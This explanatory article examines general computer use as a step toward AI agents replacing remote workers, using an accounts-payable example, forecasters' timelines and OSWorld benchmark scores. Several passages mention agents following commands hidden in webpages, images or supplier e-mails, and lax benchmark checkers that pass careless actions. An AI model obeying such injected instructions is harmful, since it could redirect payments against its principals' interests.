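# General computer use as a milestone toward drop-in remote workers

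## What is a drop-in remote worker?

A drop-in remote worker is an AI agent that could take a remote employee's place. A firm would give it an account, instructions and a role, without having to redesign the work. The term is used mainly by people who forecast AI progress. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) describes an agent that joins a company and goes through onboarding like a new hire.

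Forecasters single out remote work because remote employees receive instructions, do the work and hand it in through a computer, so software that could operate a computer as people do would have the same access to the job. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released an early version of such software in October 2024, it noted that much of modern work happens on computers. Many forecasters treat general computer use as a milestone after which AI could take over a large share of office work. Critics reply that software can have access to a job and still be far from able to do it.

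### Agents and computer use

An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions toward a goal, using software tools, with little step-by-step direction. To act, the model needs permissions and a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop in which to act. This is why Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, count all of these as parts of the agent. Computer use means operating software through the interface people use. The scaffold sends the model a screenshot, and the model returns an action, such as a left click 512 pixels across and 742 down. The scaffold performs the action and sends back a new screenshot. The loop repeats until the model requests no further action or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a manual for developers, lists 17 commands, including dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing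 key combinations and zooming in on small print. OpenAI's *Computer use* and Google's *Computer use* describe the same loop.

Programs usually exchange data through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program offers to others. Much office software has no API, or has one that covers only some of its functions. Firms used to need a bespoke connector to automate such software, as Anthropic noted when it released Claude Sonnet 4.6. But every program that people use has a screen, and an agent that works from the screen needs nothing else from the software's maker. In Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*, a customer whose agents work inside health and insurance systems with no API reports that its longest claims workflow fell from 32 minutes to 13 after an update, with a completion rate of 100%. This is one well-defined workflow, not a whole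 job, but it shows agents working in software that other programs could not easily reach.

Zhu and Cai conclude that screen control covers more software than APIs do but makes the results harder to verify. An API command names an operation, which the receiving system can check, refuse or log, while the meaning of a click depends on which window is in front, whether the page has finished loading and what the program is doing in the background. *Tactile* (2026) proposes a partial remedy in which the agent reads the labels that operating systems attach to buttons and fields for disabled users, and uses the screen image where labels are missing. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes continues without checking whether an action worked, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and evaluate the result after every step.

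### A day in accounts payable

An accounts-payable clerk pays a company's bills. The US Labor Department's O*NET OnLine database places the job under *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, a group that employed 1,613,400 people in 2024 and had median pay of $50,670 in 2025. The table lists the steps in a day's work for a hypothetical clerk who works from home for a wholesaler, and separates what she does with the computer from what else each step requires.

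| Step | Operating the computer | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices arrive by e-mail | Open the attachments; enter supplier, amount and due date | Remembering which account this supplier's bills belong to |
| She matches each invoice to the order and the delivery record | Open three records and compare the figures | Judging whether a small difference matters |
| An invoice lists 50 cartons and the delivery record 40 | Send a message to the warehouse | Asking the person who unloaded the truck, and asking again when no reply comes |
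| A supplier writes that its bank details have changed | Open the supplier's record | Judging whether the message is genuine; asking, on a phone number she already had |
| A supplier calls about a late payment | Look up the invoice | Remembering what a colleague promised last month |
| She prepares the day's payments | Select the approved invoices and submit them | Answering for the result if money goes to the wrong place |

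The middle column is computer use, and an agent that handles it well would save the clerk a lot of time. But even operating the software takes some judgment. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 24 invented errands, office processes and technical jobs, including invoice matching. The agents worked through purpose-built tools instead of a screen. The two best models completed 22 of the 24 tasks; three models completed none. The researchers then made the system give an unclear reply the first time an agent tried to change something, so that the agent could not tell whether the change had gone through. When it had, the agents finished 67 of 180 attempts, about as many as under normal conditions (70 of 180). When it had not, they finished 14. In 235 of the 310 attempts in which the unclear reply came up, the agent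 neither successfully checked what had happened nor successfully retried. These totals pool strong models with very weak ones, so they are a poor guide to what the best agent would do. But the test does isolate a habit that a payments clerk needs, which is checking the ledger before paying again when the screen freezes on "submitting".

The right-hand column contains a different kind of failure, which can occur even when every command works. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' mistakes back to the information they worked from, describes an agent checking a $45,000 consulting invoice. The agent follows a written procedure that treats anything under $50,000 as routine, but company policy has since changed to require a review by the procurement department for invoices above $25,000. The agent's database query returns a flag marking the supplier for procurement review, but the procedure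 does not mention the flag and the agent passes over it. It then finds an order for the same amount, with procurement's approval still pending, and concludes that the invoice matches. A clerk who had been there when the policy changed would probably have stopped, but one hired that morning might well have made the same mistake. This suggests that how good a clerk is depends partly on time spent in the company.

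Changed bank details are a standard method of fraud. In business e-mail compromise, criminals pose as a supplier or an executive and redirect a payment. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) puts the losses for 2025 at $3 billion. Human clerks fall for this fraud, and AI agents have an additional weakness. According to Anthropic's manual, Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in a webpage or an image, even when they conflict with the user's instructions. Anthropic has trained its models to resist such commands and added filters that look for them, but an agent handling accounts payable would still have to read an inbox that consists largely of documents from outsiders seeking payment.

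A drop-in remote worker also has to know when to ask other people for help. Among the clerks O*NET surveyed, 94% use e-mail every day and 86% talk on the phone every day. An agent can easily send a message, but it is harder to notice that it lacks a fact, work out who has it, and decide whether the matter is worth interrupting someone. Zhu and Cai describe this as delegation in reverse, in which the agent hands part of the work back to a person, who may have to supply information, approve an irreversible step or accept responsibility for a judgment the system cannot make. If the agent does this for every invoice, the firm still needs a clerk.

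Clerks are also responsible for results, and 60% of those surveyed make decisions every day that affect other people or their employer's money or reputation. According to the detailed survey results in O*NET OnLine, 26% said a mistake they could not easily correct would usually have serious consequences, while 32% said the consequences would not be serious at all. Because the stakes vary, an agent could plausibly take over some of these jobs long before others.

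### The milestone argument

The case for treating computer use as a milestone toward automating remote work has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A remote employee does the whole job through a computer.
2. An agent can operate any computer that a person can.
3. The agent has the skill and judgment that the job needs.
4. The agent costs less than the employee.
5. Therefore firms will hire the agent.

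The dispute is mostly about skill and judgment, about cost, and about the step from there to hiring.

Remote employees work entirely through a computer almost by definition, but this describes fewer people than it might seem. In the O*NET survey, 67% of clerks have face-to-face discussions every day, and the occupation's core tasks include banking cash and checks. The argument therefore applies to clerks who work from home, but only partly to those who work in an office. The milestone itself is the ability to operate any computer. Scores have risen steeply on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, but most of these tasks take fewer than ten steps, according to a count cited by Epoch AI.

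Neither point implies that an agent has skill or judgment. Zhu and Cai distinguish three ways an agent can improve: it can choose better actions (competence), it can reach more applications (coverage), or the people relying on it can become better able to authorize, check and undo what it does (assurance). Giving an agent a mouse and keyboard increases its coverage. The agent needs competence to handle the clerk's bank-details problem, and her employer's willingness to let it release payments depends on assurance.

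Supporters of the argument can reasonably reply that if the whole job passes through a computer, much of what the clerk knows has left a trace in old e-mails, chat threads and ledger notes, and an agent with access to her accounts could read all of it far faster than a new hire could. The strength of this reply depends on how much of her knowledge nobody ever wrote down. The policy change in the $45,000 case was presumably in a document somewhere, but probably no document explains what the warehouse manager means by "should be fine".

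The cost of getting reliable work from an agent includes the time people spend checking it and the losses from errors they miss. Software can work around the clock, and the median clerk earns $24.36 an hour, but a single $45,000 payment to the wrong account equals almost 90% of a clerk's median annual pay.

Hiring follows from the four premises only if a firm with a cheaper and equally good way to fill a position will fill the position that way. The firm may instead want a person it can hold responsible. It may also decide that it no longer needs the position, and rebuild its payment process around software.

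### Tasks, jobs and what "drop-in" means for the employer

Claims about automation often confuse tasks, jobs and occupations. A task is a single piece of work, such as matching an invoice to an order. The ILO (2007), the United Nations labour agency, defines a job in its international classification as the set of tasks and duties that one person performs or is expected to perform, and an occupation as a set of jobs whose main tasks and duties are highly similar. O*NET lists 28 tasks for bookkeeping clerks, and no single clerk is likely to do all of them. An agent that can do half the tasks in an occupation has therefore not replaced half the people in it, and may have replaced nobody if every person's job includes some of the other tasks.

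Work is automatable when AI could do it to the required standard, and automated when AI actually does it. The gap between the two can be wide, even with older office technology. In an O*NET survey, 21% of bookkeeping clerks said their jobs were "highly" automated and 35% said "not at all". These clerks could in principle use much the same accounting software, so at least part of the difference must come from their employers and their particular mix of tasks. Aschenbrenner expects AI to be able to do nearly all remote jobs soon, but allows that regulation and social choices could slow its adoption in fields such as medicine and law.

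A remote worker is "drop-in" if the employer need not change anything to use it. The agent logs in to the accounts a human clerk used, reads the same inbox, takes requests from the same colleagues and picks up the firm's habits as a new hire would. Firms can also automate the same work without a drop-in worker. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*, a 2026 design for business software, divides accounts payable into eight functions, including invoice capture, duplicate detection, payment execution and reconciliation with suppliers. A company that adopts such a system has to connect it to its records and decide who handles work that none of the functions covers. This may be a very good investment, but it means reorganizing a department, so the speed of automation is limited by how fast companies can reorganize. A true drop-in worker would remove that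 limit, which is why forecasters attach so much weight to it.

Users still have to make some accommodations for the tools on sale. Anthropic advises developers to specify well-defined tasks with explicit instructions for each step and to keep the agent away from sensitive data. It also warns that giving the agent a login raises the risk from hostile instructions hidden in what it reads. An accounts-payable clerk needs a login and access to sensitive data from the first day, and does the job without written instructions for each step.

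## Why do AI forecasts use the remote worker as a yardstick?

AI companies publish scores on exams and coding tests, but these scores don't measure how much paid work a model could take over. Asking when AI could do remote jobs gets closer to that, since employers already pay for the work and have standards for it. The question also leaves out physical work, so forecasters don't have to predict how soon robots will fix pipes and lift patients, a subject on which opinions differ enormously. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, for example, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when AI systems could keep themselves running without any humans. Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, thought the milestone was nearly imminent, while Lee, a journalist, thought it might never come.

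Remote work makes up a large share of the economy. The economists Dingel and Neiman estimated in 2020 that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of US wages. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI used their figure in a 2025 essay to estimate that these jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the US and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide. An AI that could do all of this work would have to be good at many unrelated occupations, so the yardstick also measures how general the AI is.

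One of those occupations is AI research. Aschenbrenner notes that researchers at the leading labs can do their whole job virtually, from reading papers and thinking of experiments to running them and interpreting the results. He calculates that the chips available in 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million such researchers, and guesses that they would fit a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less. He considers the shortage of computing power for experiments the most important obstacle. Experts disagree about how much such a speed-up would change the wider economy. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) presents a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, that aimed to find where their views differ.

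### From chatbot to remote colleague

Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published his argument in June 2024. It starts from the progress of OpenAI's models between 2019 and 2023, from GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compares to a smart high-schooler. Over that period "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms, grew by a factor of between 30,000 and a million. His best guess was that it would grow another 100,000-fold by the end of 2027, enough for a second jump in ability of the same size.

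On its own, this would produce a cleverer chatbot. Turning that chatbot into a colleague depends on what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", removing limits that keep a model from using abilities it already has. An early example was letting a model work through a math problem step by step instead of answering immediately. METR's tests gave some evidence that such changes matter. The basic version of GPT-4 completed 5% of a set of agent tasks, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and better training, tools and scaffolds raised this to nearly 40%.

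Aschenbrenner thought three further changes would be enough, or nearly enough, to produce a remote worker:

- **Onboarding.** GPT-4 was like a smart new hire five minutes after arrival, who has not read the company's documents or met the team. He proposed letting the model read all of this in its context, the text it can take in at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could already take in more than a million tokens (word fragments), and it learned to translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a dictionary and grammar materials in its context.
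- **Longer reasoning.** GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens. If people think at about 100 tokens a minute, this is a few minutes' work, while millions of tokens would correspond to months. He suspected that a fairly small amount of extra training could teach a model to plan, notice its mistakes and carry on.
- **Using a computer.** He considered this the most straightforward of the three. A model that handled images as well as text could join video calls, write to colleagues and use the firm's software.

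An agent with all of these could work independently for weeks and deliver a finished project. Aschenbrenner expected it to need far less integration work than earlier AI, so its economic value might increase suddenly.

Developers have since released models that reason at length and models that operate computers, so Aschenbrenner was right about the direction. His case for onboarding is weaker, because Gemini learned Kalamang from reference works that linguists had already written, and the average accounts-payable department has no such reference work. He said himself that the error bars were large. Training data might run out, or unhobbling might stall and leave the world with "merely expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers".

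He also uses two definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In one place he defines it as AI that can do basically all remote jobs, and in another as AI that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. These are the same milestone only if AI research is about as hard to automate as the rest of office work.

### Four, 13 or 40 years

Forecasters were using this yardstick before Aschenbrenner wrote. In *AI Timelines*, from November 2023, Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues discussed when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of four years, meaning he thought it as likely as not to happen by then. Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a median of 13 years, and Erdil gave 40. Their ranges overlapped more than one might expect from the medians. Cotra put about 25% on it happening within three or four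 years, while Erdil saw a one-in-three chance that it would take more than 75.

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil all took seriously a model in which AI progress depends mainly on computing power. Erdil gave the model about a 50% chance of having captured the important considerations, and said that if he were sure of it he would more or less agree with Cotra. But he saw no other clear route to the milestone, so he spread the rest of his probability over many decades. AI companies could still raise their spending on training very quickly, but within a few years they would need new data centers and chip factories, and growth would slow. Kokotajlo thought AI would probably reach the milestone before that slowdown, while Cotra thought it would probably be after.

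They also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Hofstadter's law is the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Erdil would apply it by multiplying the forecast time, while Kokotajlo would add about three years. Kokotajlo argued that the law describes people who imagine a project step by step, and that nobody extrapolating the growth of solar power halves the slope to be safe. His argument is good if there is a trend to extrapolate, but as Erdil later pointed out, no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work. Cotra's reason for caution was that products built on language models had taken until 2023 to become as good as she had pictured them being in 2021.

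Much of the remaining disagreement between Cotra and Erdil was about transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned to something unfamiliar. Cotra thought AI models had nothing like the range of human brains, which evolved to hunt antelope on the savannah but can also run companies. She did not expect this to stop AI from speeding up AI research, because developers could train a model on that work until it had an instinct for coding like a grizzly bear's for catching salmon. Erdil thought the lack of transfer mattered more, because he expected AI to keep "bizarre failure modes" that would make it harder to replace people across the economy. He agreed that his forecast dates would move closer to Cotra's if an AI trained on other kinds of video game could become decent at its first shooting game after about an hour of play.

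Erdil's 2025 essay adds an argument from Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers are often good at what people find hard and bad at what people find easy. Evolution has had far longer to make brains efficient at seeing, moving and coping with messy surroundings than at arithmetic. Erdil infers that AI's advantage will shrink as it takes on work that suits the brain better. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at agent tasks such as online research. He concludes that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaces. If chip prices keep falling at the present rate, then 20 years from now $10 trillion a year would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. This estimate is rough because nobody knows whether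 AI will use its computing power more or less efficiently than a brain does.

Erdil's other argument extrapolates from the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. If that revenue kept growing exponentially, in seven or eight years it would match the $20 trillion that remote workers earn. Erdil expects the growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s. He therefore gives a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten. A commenter on Sharmake's repost objected that Nvidia's sales measure the inputs to AI rather than its output. This seems right, since customers buy chips for future work that the AI may never do.

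Erdil's median fell from 40 years in the dialogue to 30 in a later comment and about 20 in the essay, although "full" automation is if anything a stricter standard than 99%. In 2023 he imagined a leading AI company earning about $30 billion a year after ten years, and early in 2025 a reviewer of the dialogue calculated that OpenAI was on course to reach that in 2026. Cotra also moved her dates earlier, because agents had taken about half as long as she expected to learn to do programming tasks of a few hours.

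### The remote worker in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo later turned his view into a month-by-month story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which trains its models above all to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo told the columnist Ross Douthat to think of the story's agents as virtual remote workers.

In the story, the agents of 2025 take instructions over workplace chat like employees, but they are unreliable. By early 2026 OpenBrain's Agent-1 resembles "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management", and the company's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without it. In March 2027 Agent-3 surpasses every human programmer. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. But its research goes only about four times faster, because people still have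 to choose the experiments and the experiments take time to run.

General office work comes later, in the July 2027 chapter, "The Cheap Remote Worker". OpenBrain releases a smaller model to the public, Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-3 and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. A critic objected that a model trained so heavily for AI research might outperform OpenBrain's staff but still be unable to replace almost anyone in other fields. One of the scenario's writers replied with a guess that in other remote jobs it would be about as good as the median employee or worse, but still quite capable.

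Erdil rejects this order of events. He argues that forecasters leave out the messy detail of a researcher's job when they reduce it to writing code and reasoning about results, and that automating it should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. He also doubts that extra research effort would help much without more computing power and data. He gave a 10% chance that, within ten years, progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold for at least a few months without a large increase in computing power.

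So far, AI has clearly affected coding first. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, cites surveys of Anthropic staff in which the typical estimate of how much AI speeds up coding rose from 1.25 times to four times in seven months. METR's study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo estimates two times. These estimates vary so widely that it is hard to tell how fast the effect is growing. Coding is also only part of a researcher's job, so Erdil could still be right about the rest.

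The title *AI 2027* makes the forecast look more definite than it was. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. That median had moved to 2028 by publication, according to *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario's prose. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the single most likely year. Lifland's own median for an AI that could outdo the best human coders was 2030.

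### What counts as reaching the milestone

Forecasters who use the remote worker as a yardstick differ on what share of jobs AI must be able to do. Whether AI meets a 99% threshold depends almost entirely on the hardest jobs. One commenter on the 2023 dialogue argued that AI would have to complete software projects that take a skilled person a week, because jobs at least that demanding make up more than 1% of remote work. AI could fail at all of those jobs and still meet a 90% threshold. Alexander uses the lower figure, defining AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and on Astral Codex Ten he gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027.

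A threshold of 95% of remote jobs caused confusion in another online exchange. One participant defined AGI as AI that can learn new things, and did not expect it to meet that threshold right away. The other asked whether meeting it might take several more years, in which case they disagreed much less than their forecast dates suggested.

It also matters whether a forecast is about work that AI could automate or work that firms have actually automated. The 2023 question was about work that AI could automate. Erdil thought that even with perfect digital copies of a productive person, the economy would take a few years to change, perhaps as long as a decade, because people would not start using the copies immediately. Alexander also expects adoption to be slow. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a median of four years between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that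 is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He expects the first kind to take longer than that to spread through the economy, so many offices would still be adopting it when the second kind arrives.

Leaving robots out of the yardstick makes little difference to someone who expects very fast progress. Kokotajlo, for example, thought that AI able to do 99% of remote tasks and AI able to do 99% of all tasks would probably arrive in the same year.

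### Forecasts in 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes dates for two milestones, one narrower than the remote worker and one broader. The narrower one is the automated coder, which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The update moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The broader milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland's median for this went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, then came forward by about a year and a half in spring 2026.

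Other forecasters revised their forecasts in the same directions. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), only one of the people it tracks moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

A later update from the AI Futures Project moved the dates slightly closer again. In a simple calculation of when the automated coder will arrive, Kokotajlo assumes that AI now makes coding twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The automated coder would therefore arrive in spring 2028, counting from mid-2026. The group also estimates that the real world has moved at 70% to 90% of the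 pace in *AI 2027*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a much larger panel. In April and May, panelists answered questions about an AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI exists. If so, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median was 2047. Including the 20% chance that it does not happen this century would move the experts' median to about 2057, although medians from a panel do not combine exactly.

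| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra and colleagues, November 2023 | 99% of fully remote jobs | Kokotajlo 2027, Cotra 2036, Erdil 2063 |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Basically all remote jobs | 2027 |
| Erdil, reposted by Sharmake, 2025 | All remote work | About 2045 |
| Lifland, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About 2033 |
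| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if before 2100 |

The forecasts differ partly because they make different assumptions. The AI Futures Project now gives dates for a world that develops AI as fast as is technically feasible, while the panel's question doesn't assume this. But the definitions cannot explain the gap of more than 15 years between Lifland and the panel, because matching top experts at virtually everything is at least as demanding as beating 90th-percentile professionals. Lifland and the panel appear to disagree about how fast AI will progress, particularly about whether it will accelerate its own development.

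The panel's shorter-range forecasts suggest it may be underestimating that speed, at least for software. It also predicted the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

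## When was reliable computer use predicted, and what happened?

Most forecasts of fully automated remote work are for dates still years away. Forecasts about computer use are easier to check, because several named a score on a public test and a date that has now passed. The test was usually OSWorld, which researchers at the University of Hong Kong released in April 2024. Scores on it rose faster than most forecasters expected. It is harder to say whether agents can now use a computer reliably, partly because results on the newer versions of the test differ widely.

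### How OSWorld scores a task

Each OSWorld task gives the model a written instruction and a virtual computer running Linux, sometimes with a file already open. One task is to duplicate the last two slides in a presentation. The model works until it marks the task as finished. A program then compares the state of the machine with a target state, without checking the steps the model took. About 8% of the 361 tasks are impossible by design, usually because the software lacks the requested feature, and the model passes these by reporting that they can't be done.

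Checking only the end state lets thousands of attempts be scored automatically, but the checks can be too lax or too strict. Epoch AI went through every task and found one in which a user asks to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet because its cells are too big. The sheet opens at 260% and the checker accepts any lower figure, so a model that zooms out to an unreadable 10% passes. Another task asks for rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The checker fails any model that doesn't set both times to noon, a requirement that isn't in the instruction. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks had errors serious enough to invalidate them, a rate it considers normal for AI benchmarks.

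The college students tested in the original OSWorld paper scored about 72%. They took a median of two minutes per task, and some probably had to learn programs such as the image editor GIMP as they went. Epoch AI assumes that they failed through a mix of ambiguous instructions, broken tasks and lack of motivation. Office workers who use the same programs every day would presumably do better, so a model that scores 75% has not necessarily overtaken them.

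In July 2025 the same research team released OSWorld-Verified, which changed the instructions and the scoring code for most tasks. The team has since changed another 10% or so of the instructions. Scores rise without any improvement in the models when a correction makes an impossible task possible, so scores from 2024 and 2026 are not directly comparable. The students who set the human baseline took the original version and would probably have done better on the corrected one. About 10% of tasks use live websites, and these tasks can become harder or impossible when a site changes.

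A model can also score high without being skilled with a mouse. Epoch AI found that a model could do about 15% of the tasks by typing commands into a terminal, and could replace much of the clicking in another 30% with short programs. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 downloaded two software packages to put contact details from a set of documents into an Excel table. Models with tools for running code score considerably higher than models that have only the screen.

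### Forecasts for 2025

At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the website AI Digest that asked its readers to forecast AI progress that year. The median forecast was that the best OSWorld score would rise from 24.5% to 60% by the end of the year, but it rose further. Epoch AI first reported the year-end score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, about level with the human baseline. Forecasters could also give a range they were 80% sure of, and 86% of the valid ranges contained the right answer, so the group's level of uncertainty was about right.

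Respondents who gave high forecasts tended to see the tasks as engineering problems that labs could solve with enough work. Those who gave low forecasts thought OSWorld required a good understanding of images, which language models lacked. Epoch AI considers the second argument overstated, since much of the test can be done without the graphical interface. So some of the pessimists may have been right about how badly models read screens but overestimated how much this would lower their scores.

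*AI 2027* forecast a score of 65% on the benchmark by mid-2025, which was a few months too early. No system had reached this by midsummer, but Epoch AI's review of the benchmark, written after the July update, put the best models at almost 70%.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the rest of its 2025 predictions from AI 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The overall pace was roughly 0.65, but the figure depends on the averaging method because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. Averaging the categories gives between 0.58 and 0.66, while averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. To its credit, the group prefers the lower figures, which make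 its own forecasts look less accurate.

The scenario's biggest miss was in coding. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. The length of coding task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew either on schedule or at two-thirds of the predicted pace, depending on whether it is compared with the graph the team first published, which contained an error, or the corrected version. The predicted pace also increases over time. A central version of the team's model implies that AI will complete coding tasks of about three working weeks by the end of 2026, while the longest METR had measured by spring 2026 was about three hours.

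*AI 2027* also predicted that in mid-2025 companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but that these agents would "struggle to get widespread usage". The AI Futures Project marks this prediction as correct. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, but few people began using it regularly. Coding agents did much better. By September 2025, Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

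### What company leaders and commentators expected

Public statements are harder to grade than scores because they are often vague. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a blog post, *Reflections*, that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Almost no outcome could prove that wrong, because he wrote only that it might happen. If it is read as a prediction that it would happen, it was right about programming and wrong about most other office work. Even in programming, the effect on output was uncertain. In a randomized trial by METR, experienced developers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

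Anthropic's head of security, Jason Clinton, told Axios in April 2025 that he expected AI "virtual employees" to begin appearing on company networks within a year. He meant agents with their own memories, roles and company accounts. He predicted only that they would begin to appear, so a few pilot projects would be enough to make him right. By 2026 some firms had agents working inside their software, like the insurance-claims agents described earlier, but those agents carried out a defined workflow rather than holding a role.

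Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in May 2025 and, by Patel's account, expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. A user could tell such an agent to do their taxes, and it would search their e-mail and orders, write to people for missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and submit the form. Patel was skeptical because an agent might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded, which makes training slow, and because developers had no collection of recorded computer sessions comparable to the text of the internet. He gave an even chance that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent manager could in a week.

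Aschenbrenner was right to expect computer use soon, since Anthropic released its first version four months after he published his argument.

| Forecast | Prediction | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | AI can do basically all remote jobs by 2027 | Agents still fail many long computer tasks | Not yet due |
| AI Digest survey, start of 2025 | 60% on OSWorld by the end of 2025 | 72.6% | Too low |
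| Altman, January 2025 | Agents may join the workforce in 2025 and change companies' output | Coding agents spread quickly, general ones did not | Half right |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025 | Passed in the second half of the year | A few months early |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Computer-using assistants go on sale but few people use them | They did, and few people used them | Right |
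| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too high |
| Clinton, April 2025 | Virtual employees begin to appear within a year | Agents ran some workflows but did not hold roles | Partly right |
| Douglas and Bricken, May 2025 | Reliable computer use, including taxes, by the end of 2026 | Best published all-or-nothing score on long tasks was 41.7% in late summer 2026 | Nearly due, looks too early |
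| Patel, June 2025 | Even chance of AI doing a small business's taxes by 2028 | | Not yet due |

### Scores in 2026

Within a few months, models passed the human baseline on OSWorld-Verified by a clear margin. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 47.3%. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0%, which OpenAI compared with 72.4% for people, according to DevStyler. By June, GPT-5.5 had scored 78.7%, Claude Opus 4.8 83.4% and Claude Fable 5 85.0%, according to company-reported figures collected by R&D World (2026). Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview had scored 85.4%, so its newer models were no longer improving on this test. If about a tenth of the tasks are still broken, there was little room for higher scores.

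OSWorld-V2, which companies also call OSWorld 2.0, has much longer tasks. An agent might have to book a hotel suite, buy a train ticket or combine two pictures in an image editor. In July 2026 the best model tested completed 20.6% of the tasks, according to Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026). The comparison included GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5, which was already on sale, so the best AI available could probably have done somewhat better.

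Much of the gap between the July figure and the far higher later results comes from scoring. The July figure counts only tasks the agent completed in full, while many later figures include partial credit. An agent that enters nine of ten invoices correctly might earn 90% for the task under partial credit and nothing under all-or-nothing scoring. Vellum, which makes software for building AI agents, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% with partial credit on the tasks released in August 2026 and completed 41.7% of them in full. A manager who intends to check the work anyway may care more about the partial-credit score, but full completion matters more for work such as entering suppliers' bank details, where one error can misdirect a payment.

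| Version of the test | Scoring | Results |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified, June 2026 | All or nothing | Fable 5 85.0%, Opus 4.8 83.4%, GPT-5.5 78.7% |
| OSWorld-V2, July 2026 | All or nothing | Best model tested 20.6% |
| OSWorld-V2, August tasks, Anthropic's settings | All or nothing | Fable 5.1 41.7%, Opus 5 39.6%, Fable 5 36.1% |
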